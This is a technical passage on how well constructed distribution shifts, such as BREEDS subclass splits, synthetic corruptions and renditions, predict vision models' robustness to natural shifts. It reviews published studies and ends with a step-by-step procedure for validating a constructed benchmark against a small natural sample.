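A developer who wants a system to recognize polar bears in fog should train it on polar bears and on fog. In the CLIP experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Li and colleagues likewise found, in the noisy-digit experiments of *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, that adapting CLIP to a shift it handled badly made it more robust in general.

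This is a good reply if the question is whether a particular system works on particular data. The test pictures must resemble the ones the model will meet in use and must not be copies or near duplicates of its training pictures, but it doesn't matter if the model trained on other polar bears. If the question is whether a training method generalizes beyond its data, the training data must contain no pictures of that kind at all.

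### How current vision-language models score

No one appears to have published BREEDS, ImageNet-C or LAION-C scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest recent results are for open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them on 49 image changes, with 133 settings in total. The nine models in its main comparison answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly on clean pictures from MMBench, a general multiple-choice test.

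Most changes did little harm. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points on average, but 30 in its worst setting. Across the nine models, mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and severe darkening by only 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity, although a flip can also change the right answer to a question about position.

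These models might cope well with noise and compression because they saw these changes often in training, but the experiment can't show this because nobody measured how often each change occurs in their training data. The scores also depend partly on language, since Qwen3-VL-8B got 42% of the MMBench questions right without any picture.

*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the distortion in a picture. Guessing scores 25%, GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, the best of 18 models scored 61.9%, and the majority vote of human annotators scored 65.7%. A model can do badly on this test and still recognize the object in the picture.

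Anyone who runs BREEDS on such a model should list all the superclasses in the prompt, because the choice of wrong options affects accuracy. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy with four options was 10% to 15% lower when the wrong options were classes that networks often confuse with the right one than when they were random classes.

### Checks and repairs

Training from scratch is the cleanest way to ensure that the model has not already seen the shift. BREEDS has enough images for this, but many other benchmarks do not; PACS, for example, has only 9,991. Training from scratch also requires a full training run for every method and every split. The results apply to networks that few developers would now use, and a method that helps a small network trained from scratch may not help a large pretrained one.

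Another option is to remove the target subclasses from pretraining. For Living-17, this would mean pretraining on ImageNet without the 34 target classes, with a separate run for each split. The remaining 966 classes would still include more than 100 dog breeds, so the model would have trained on many classes similar to the papillon, though not on the papillon itself. This test is easier than the original and needs its own baseline.

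Removing images from web data takes far more resources. To get clean photographs and renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded over 60% of a 200-million-picture collection, and each CLIP model then took several days to train on four or eight A100 processors. Removing polar bears would require a detector that finds nearly all of them, including those whose captions don't mention bears.

Near duplicates can be removed from the test set without retraining the model, but finding them requires computing features for the whole training set. Even a public training set may no longer be fully available. Because of dead links, the 2023 team had only 377 million of LAION's 400 million pictures. Outsiders can't search the undisclosed data behind a commercial model. The result also depends on the similarity threshold, and even if a search finds no copies, the training set may still contain other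 pictures of the same kind.

New corruptions are easier to make than new photographs, but checking that they are new takes work. Laugros and colleagues trained 30 networks over two weeks on a single processor to compute their overlap scores for ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruptions into validation and test sets that don't resemble each other, so that researchers can tune on one and report on the other. A corruption also stops being new once models train on it. LAION-C has been public since 2025, and later models may have trained on its images or on similar ones.

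A private test set stays useful longer, but its owner has to collect and label the pictures, run other people's models on them, and limit how often each team can submit, since every reported score reveals a little about the test set. Outsiders also can't check the labels for mistakes. Hiding only the labels gives less protection. Kisel and colleagues, for example, had not released their labels when they ran their tests, but the pictures had been public for years.

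A web-trained model can only be tested on a new subclass if that subclass is missing from its training data. Private photographs of polar bears would not meet this condition, because every such model has been trained on other images of polar bears. A newly discovered species or an unreleased product might, but such subclasses are scarce, and a new species may look so much like a known relative that the test is easy.

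## Whether results on constructed shifts predict results on natural ones

A Living-17 score fairly measures performance on the benchmark's held-out subclasses, such as polar bears, if the training data contains none of them. Developers usually want to predict performance on other data, such as the animals a wildlife camera will photograph next year. Whether the benchmark helps with that depends on what they want to claim.

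### Three claims and the evidence they need

The easiest claim to support is that a failure exists, such as a network classifying white dogs as foxes. Supporting it requires correct labels and pictures that people can classify correctly. If a program made the shift, it also requires a few natural pictures that cause the same error, because a network that fails in computer-generated fog may be reacting to an artifact of the program. Adversarial attacks need less checking against natural pictures, because a real attacker can run the same computation.

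A benchmark can also support the claim that one model or training method is better than another, but only if models that do well on the constructed shift also do well on the natural one. This agreement should hold after controlling for accuracy on the source data, because a network that is better at everything will score higher on both tests.

Predicting a model's specific accuracy in the field takes the most evidence, and even a perfect correlation with benchmark scores isn't enough. If three models score 60%, 65% and 70% on a benchmark and 40%, 45% and 50% in the field, the correlation is 1, but each benchmark score is 20 points too high as a prediction of accuracy in the field.

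Most of the research concerns the comparison between models, and its results seem to conflict.

### Corruptions and attacks against new photographs

The best-known negative result comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with changes intended to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. They calculated each model's effective robustness on synthetic and natural shifts, meaning its accuracy beyond what its source accuracy predicts.

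Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. If about 120 such models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation would be roughly 0.06 to 0.40. Corruption results may therefore weakly predict ImageNetV2 results, but attack results apparently don't.

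The correlations are low partly because there was hardly any effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Source accuracy explained almost all the variation between ordinary models, and among the more accurate models the largest gain above the line was 2.1 points, from a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. When models differ this little, even a good predictor will correlate weakly with the differences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts.

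Averaging results over many corruptions could also hide a few useful ones. Results on brightness and Gaussian blur correlated better than most with results on newly collected datasets, but no single synthetic test consistently predicted results on all the natural shifts. Models trained with brightness changes or blur also had little effective robustness on those datasets, so a corruption can help rank existing models without being useful for training.

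The two notable exceptions were video datasets. On the video-frame test, adversarial training put networks above the trend line but made ResNet-50s less accurate. The second dataset showed the same pattern, with an average gain of 4.9 points above the line and a loss of 0.7 points in accuracy.

The other exception is ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of altering training pictures, was 11.2 points above the line there. One adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than the matching network without adversarial training. These results give some support to the use of synthetic tests.

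### Where synthetic training helped and where it didn't

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R and several other natural tests in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, and used them to argue that gains on synthetic benchmarks can carry over to natural ones. In one of the other tests, StreetView StoreFronts, a network sorts pictures of shops into 20 kinds of business. The training pictures were all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changes one thing, such as the year, the camera or the country.

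The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better. The ImageNet column covers the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R.

| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Shops, same conditions | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
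| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on the renditions in ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and left the ordinary ImageNet error almost unchanged, so better general quality can't explain the gain. The sizes of the gains also roughly follow the synthetic results. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ImageNet-C error by 17.1 points, AugMix alone by 8.9 and stylized training by 5.7. The corresponding gains on ImageNet-R were 10.7, 5.0 and 5.4. Three methods are too few to establish a correlation, but the best of them on ImageNet-C was also the best on ImageNet-R.

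That choice would not have helped with French shops. Testing on images from France roughly doubled every network's error, and the error was 2.4 points higher with DeepAugment than without it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this is because building styles and storefront designs differ in France, and none of the alterations imitate those differences. Renditions, by contrast, differ from photographs mainly in texture and local detail, which the alterations do change.

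This largely reconciles the two papers. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's own collection process, so there is no reason to expect its images to contain the kind of damage that noise training prepares a network for. Results on synthetic shifts seem more likely to carry over to natural ones when both change the same features of the image.

The most direct check of that idea compares artificial and natural versions of the same defect. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, and report that results on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs correlate with results on these. People had labelled the photographs "blurry" for their own reasons, so no benchmark designer chose the amount or type of blur.

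### Real snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a similar comparison for weather. They tested semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or person. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes pictures at severity 3. The natural test was ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in rain, snow and fog.

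The score was mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area that either of them covers, then averages over classes. These are the correlations across networks:

| Synthetic test | Natural test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
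| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that testers don't need to photograph real bad weather, but the other rows are a good reason to keep doing it. Synthetic fog would have been little help in choosing a network for foggy roads, and synthetic frost would have been more useful. The weak result for brightness is less surprising, because that corruption makes a picture lighter and night makes it darker.

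These correlations also use raw scores, which are not adjusted for performance on clean pictures. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a much larger set of tests from the same Mannheim research group, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It reports that models that do better on clean pictures also tend to do better on corrupted ones. Better models could therefore lead on both synthetic and real weather, even if results on one added nothing to what clean performance already predicts about the other.

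A partial correlation removes the part that clean performance explains. If $c$ is the score on corrupted pictures, $n$ the score in natural bad weather and $s$ the score on clean pictures, it is

$$r_{cn\cdot s}=\frac{r_{cn}-r_{cs}\,r_{ns}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cs}^2)(1-r_{ns}^2)}}.$$

The published correlation between scores on constructed and natural shifts, $r_{cn}=0.759$, does not show whether the constructed test adds anything to what clean scores already predict. If clean scores have a correlation of 0.87 with both, the partial correlation controlling for clean scores is about 0.01, and the constructed test adds almost nothing. If clean scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with both, the partial correlation is 0.68, and most of the relationship remains.

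General model quality may not fully explain these correlations. Brightening at severity 3 usually does little damage, so scores on brightened pictures should be close to clean scores. Their correlation with scores at night was only 0.27, which suggests that clean performance is a poor guide to at least that part of ACDC. This evidence is indirect, but partial correlations that control for clean scores could settle the question.

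The segmentation result therefore doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues. They removed the effect of source accuracy before correlating, and their natural datasets didn't contain the conditions that the corruptions imitate. A developer who only wants the best available network for snowy streets can reasonably use the raw correlation of 0.867, but showing that a training method makes networks more robust to snow requires a comparison that holds clean performance fixed.

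### Extending the result to motion and depth

Several later benchmarks cover tasks for which real bad-weather data are harder to get, such as estimating optical flow and disparity. Optical flow is the motion of each visible point between two video frames. Disparity is the sideways offset of each point between a stereo camera's two pictures, from which the point's distance can be calculated.

In *DISPBENCH*, Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested disparity networks on synthetic corruptions. In an appendix, they cite the segmentation correlation and call it "a safe assumption" that the same holds for optical flow, while noting that no comparable real-world dataset exists for optical flow. The assumption isn't safe, because it would have failed for fog even within segmentation, and optical flow can fail in ways that a single image can't reveal. For example, rain moves between frames,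 so a network may report the motion of the drops instead of the motion of the street behind them. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) makes the related point that corruption tests designed for still images don't test for failures in matching one frame to the next.

In the same disparity study, a newer network called STTR was less robust than the older GWCNet to every corruption on KITTI, which consists of real driving pictures. The pattern was different on computer-generated scenes, and the researchers found no correlation between the two datasets. Only two architectures were available for both datasets, which is too few to support their conclusion that driving simulators can't stand in for real conditions. The results do show that changing the underlying pictures can reverse a comparison, even with the same corruption programs.

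Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, went further by comparing optical-flow networks on some real data. The benchmark applies 20 corruptions to rendered video and measures how far each one moves a network's prediction from its prediction on the clean frames. Rain moved predictions by an average of 9 to 64 pixels, depending on the network, while a brightness change moved them by 0.2 to 2.7 pixels.

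To test real noise, they used an algorithm to estimate the noise in each KITTI frame and picked the noisiest 10%. These frames have no clean versions, so the researchers compared each network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the other frames. They divided the difference by the network's clean error to remove some of the effect of its general quality. Networks that resisted artificial noise mostly resisted real noise too. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected. Oei and colleagues suspect that it memorized KITTI during training.

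This evidence about noise is encouraging, but it covers nine networks and includes no correlation coefficient. It doesn't validate the benchmark's overall ranking, because rain, snow and other weather effects dominate the average. FlowNet2 was the most robust to noise but ranked eighth of nine overall. The noisy frames may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being darker, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of noise.

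### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

Effective robustness is measured against a baseline, which usually relies on the assumption that higher source accuracy brings higher target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between the two on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on satellite and wildlife images. The correlation held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training. It was weaker for some CIFAR-10 corruptions and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to test cancer detection at a new hospital.

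In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17, starting with ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, longer training usually raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy.

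They then trained 24,000 more last layers with a method that pushes the models to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies. Target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell, so the models that did best at the old hospitals were not the best at the new one. Experiments on five other datasets showed some kind of trade-off between source and target accuracy on four, including Waterbirds.

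A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the object alone lets a model classify 80% of pictures correctly in both distributions, and the background alone gives the right answer for 90% of source pictures but 50% of target pictures. If a model follows the background on a randomly chosen share $w$ of pictures and the object on the rest, its accuracies are

$$\text{source}=80+10w,\qquad \text{target}=80-30w.$$

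Each one-point gain on the source comes with a three-point loss on the target. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where adding a feature lowers the source error but raises the target error if the feature's relationship to the label changes enough between source and target.

They also explain why earlier studies could miss the pattern. When they plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten underlying networks on one graph, the falling trends disappeared. The models instead formed a nearly vertical line, with similar source accuracies and very different target accuracies. Researchers who keep only the version of each model with the best source accuracy discard most of the evidence for a trade-off.

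That vertical line is one of four patterns that Wenzel and colleagues reported in a larger 2022 study, which Teney and colleagues summarize. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many pretrained networks on many datasets. On some datasets, target accuracy rose with source accuracy. On others, models with equal source accuracy had very different target accuracies, every model did badly on the target, or the two accuracies had no clear relationship. They saw no dataset where target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. A conclusion about which models generalize best can therefore hold on one dataset and fail on another, even when all the shifts are natural.

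Label errors can also reverse the usual positive relationship between source and target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), among networks trained on satellite images with many wrong labels, those with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The positive relationship returned when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks memorized the wrong ones.

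### Whether the natural benchmarks test the intended shift

If a constructed test fails to predict results on a natural benchmark, the natural benchmark may be flawed. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular natural benchmarks are unsuitable for studying spurious correlations. A model that relies on a spurious feature should gain accuracy on the source and lose accuracy on the target. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes that reliance, and show that target accuracy no longer rises with source accuracy when those conditions hold. On most of the leading datasets they checked, target accuracy still rose with source accuracy.

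Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article about this work, gives the example of a model trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. If the test cows also stand on grass, a model that classifies by background will pass. Results on a constructed test with cows on sand might then show no relationship with the "natural" results, even though the constructed test better measures the model's reliance on background.

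A dataset with a rising trend can still show how much accuracy drops with a new camera or hospital, and harmful spurious correlations may be uncommon in some applications. But a rising trend may not rule them out. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to find coherent subsets of standard target sets in which higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the target images.

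An average can hide a subset of pictures on which target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. If each additional point of source accuracy comes with a two-point rise in target accuracy on half the pictures and a one-point fall on the other half, the overall trend is still a rise of half a point. A validation study should therefore report results for recognizable groups of natural pictures as well as for the full set.

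Good results on standard benchmarks may be weak evidence of how a large pretrained model will handle an unfamiliar domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains within these benchmarks are not well separated, and that CLIP already does well on them without further training, possibly because it has seen similar pictures. The paper therefore fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it under larger changes in both appearance and labels.

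The kind of shift also affects which training methods do well. *OoD Bench* (2022) measured two kinds of shift in existing datasets and grouped the datasets by which kind dominated. Methods that did well in one group showed limitations in the other. Results on a constructed shift can therefore predict results well on some natural datasets but poorly on others, and averaging over all the natural datasets would make the constructed shift look like a mediocre predictor.

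### What carries over from a BREEDS split

BREEDS avoids some of the difficulties with artificial noise and fog, because only its pattern of absences and its proportions are artificial.

In a strict BREEDS test, every target picture belongs to an unseen subclass. In use, most pictures would probably show familiar ones. If unseen subclasses make up a share $u$ of the pictures, and nothing else changes, expected accuracy is

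$$A_{\text{use}}=(1-u)A_s+u\,A_t,$$

where $A_s$ is accuracy on familiar subclasses and $A_t$ is accuracy on unseen ones. The original ResNet-50 scored 92.4% and 58.2% on Living-17. With a tenth of the pictures from unseen subclasses, its accuracy would be 89.0%, so the overall drop would be 3.4 points instead of 34.

The share of pictures from unseen subclasses, $u$, can also change which model is better. Suppose model A scores 92% on familiar subclasses and 58% on unseen ones, and model B scores 90% and 62%. Model B is ahead only if $u$ is more than a third. A BREEDS leaderboard that ranked models by target accuracy would put B first, but most users would be better off with A. Reporting both accuracies lets users apply their own value of $u$.

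Equal group sizes matter for a similar reason, since real collections are seldom so balanced. Users can reweight the score for each superclass to correct for unequal proportions in the test, but this doesn't correct for unequal variety in training, which changes what the network learns. A strict split also doesn't show what happens when a subclass has 5 or 50 training pictures, which may be more common in practice than having none.

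Subclasses missing from real training data aren't missing at random, and some will closely resemble a familiar subclass while others won't. The "good" and "bad" splits in the BREEDS code cover both cases, so reporting results on these and on random splits would give a range of plausible accuracy losses, though the real loss could fall outside it.

Hendrycks and colleagues split one collection of shop images by year, camera or country. Changing the year or the camera raised a standard network's error by at most 1.4 points, while changing the country to France raised it by 29.5. Testing only the year and the camera would have made the network look robust.

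The comparisons of synthetic and natural results above involve corruptions, attacks and new image sources. None of them tests whether models rank the same way on a BREEDS split and on subclasses missing from a real training set. The closest evidence concerns groups already seen in training. According to Teney and colleagues' summary, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared accuracy on different subpopulations of the same data and found curved relationships, with a negative correlation for some models and a positive one for others. A straight-line baseline would misjudge effective robustness in such a case.

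A wildlife database could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train models on the species that had enough labelled photographs by a certain date, then test them on related species whose first photographs arrived later. They would also split the earlier species at random, holding out the same number of species for testing. If the random splits ranked the models in the same order as the later arrivals did, that would support using random splits to compare models, at least for wildlife. If accuracy dropped by different amounts in the two tests, random splits would still predict accuracy in use poorly.

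The iNaturalist split by Su and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because it still chooses which species to hold out at random.

### Checking a constructed shift against a small natural sample

A developer doesn't need a large benchmark to find out whether a constructed shift is useful for one application. A few hundred well-chosen pictures and a varied set of models can go a long way. For a test of unseen subclasses, the steps are:

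1. Write down the claim and the smallest difference that would matter, before looking at any scores.
2. Collect natural pictures of subclasses that the training set really lacked. From the same cameras and places, collect pictures of familiar subclasses as a control.
3. Ask people to label the pictures without seeing any model's answers. Remove duplicates and pictures whose correct label remains unclear.
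4. Gather at least 20 models. Include ordinary ones with a wide range of accuracies, versions with and without each training change of interest, and several seeds and stopping points.
5. Test every model on the constructed source and target and on both natural sets.
6. Fit one baseline to the ordinary models on the constructed data and another on the natural data. Correlate the models' distances from the two baselines.
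7. Predict natural accuracy on unseen subclasses from source accuracy alone, then from source accuracy and constructed target accuracy together. Compare the errors on types of model left out of the fit.
8. For each training change, check whether it raises or lowers accuracy on both the constructed and the natural targets.

Choosing natural pictures for step 2 only from one model's mistakes would make that model look worse than it is and distort the comparison with the others. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that this distorted the results. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while above that level each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

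The control pictures show familiar subclasses and come from the same cameras as the natural pictures of unseen subclasses, so they separate the effect of unseen subclasses from that of the new source. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 92% to 58% on the constructed split, and it scores 61% on the natural pictures of unseen subclasses and 84% on the controls. Unseen subclasses then account for 23 points of the 31-point natural drop, and the change of source accounts for the other 8. The constructed split's 34-point drop overstates the effect of the new subclasses by about half, although the two total drops are almost equal.

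Step 7 is the most useful test of whether the benchmark is worth running. If adding the constructed score to source accuracy doesn't reduce the prediction error, the score provides no extra useful information. Step 8 guards against the problem seen with brightness and blur, where a test could help rank existing models even though training on the same change brought little benefit.

Small samples make a real relationship look weaker. If $\sigma$ is the true spread of effective robustness between models and $e$ is the sampling error of one model's natural score relative to the others, then roughly

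$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+e^2}}.$$

If a test uses 500 natural pictures of unseen subclasses, and exactly one of any two models is right on 20% of them, then $e$ is about $\sqrt{0.2/(2\times500)}$, or 1.4 points. If the models truly differ by about two points, a correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.65. With 20 models, the 95% range around 0.65 runs from 0.29 to 0.85. That is enough to reject zero correlation between the two tests, but the strength of the correlation remains very uncertain. The formula also ignores errors in the constructed scores and in the baselines, so the real uncertainty is larger.

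More pictures reduce $e$, and more models narrow the range. Twenty versions of nearly the same network narrow it much less than 20 different networks do, because their errors tend to coincide. A developer who can't find enough suitable models should report the direction of each difference and leave out the correlation.

A random sample of pictures from the intended use predicts one model's accuracy there better than a constructed benchmark does. If the model is 60% accurate, 500 such pictures give a margin of error of about 4.3 points, without any assumption about how constructed and natural shifts relate. The constructed benchmark is still useful for testing conditions that the sample doesn't cover, and for comparing many later models without collecting new pictures each time.

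If the two tests disagree, the developer can change the constructed one, for example by holding out more distant subclasses or using a different type of fog. Each change made to improve the match also fits the test to the natural pictures already used, so the developer needs a new natural sample to check the revised test, ideally from another season or place.
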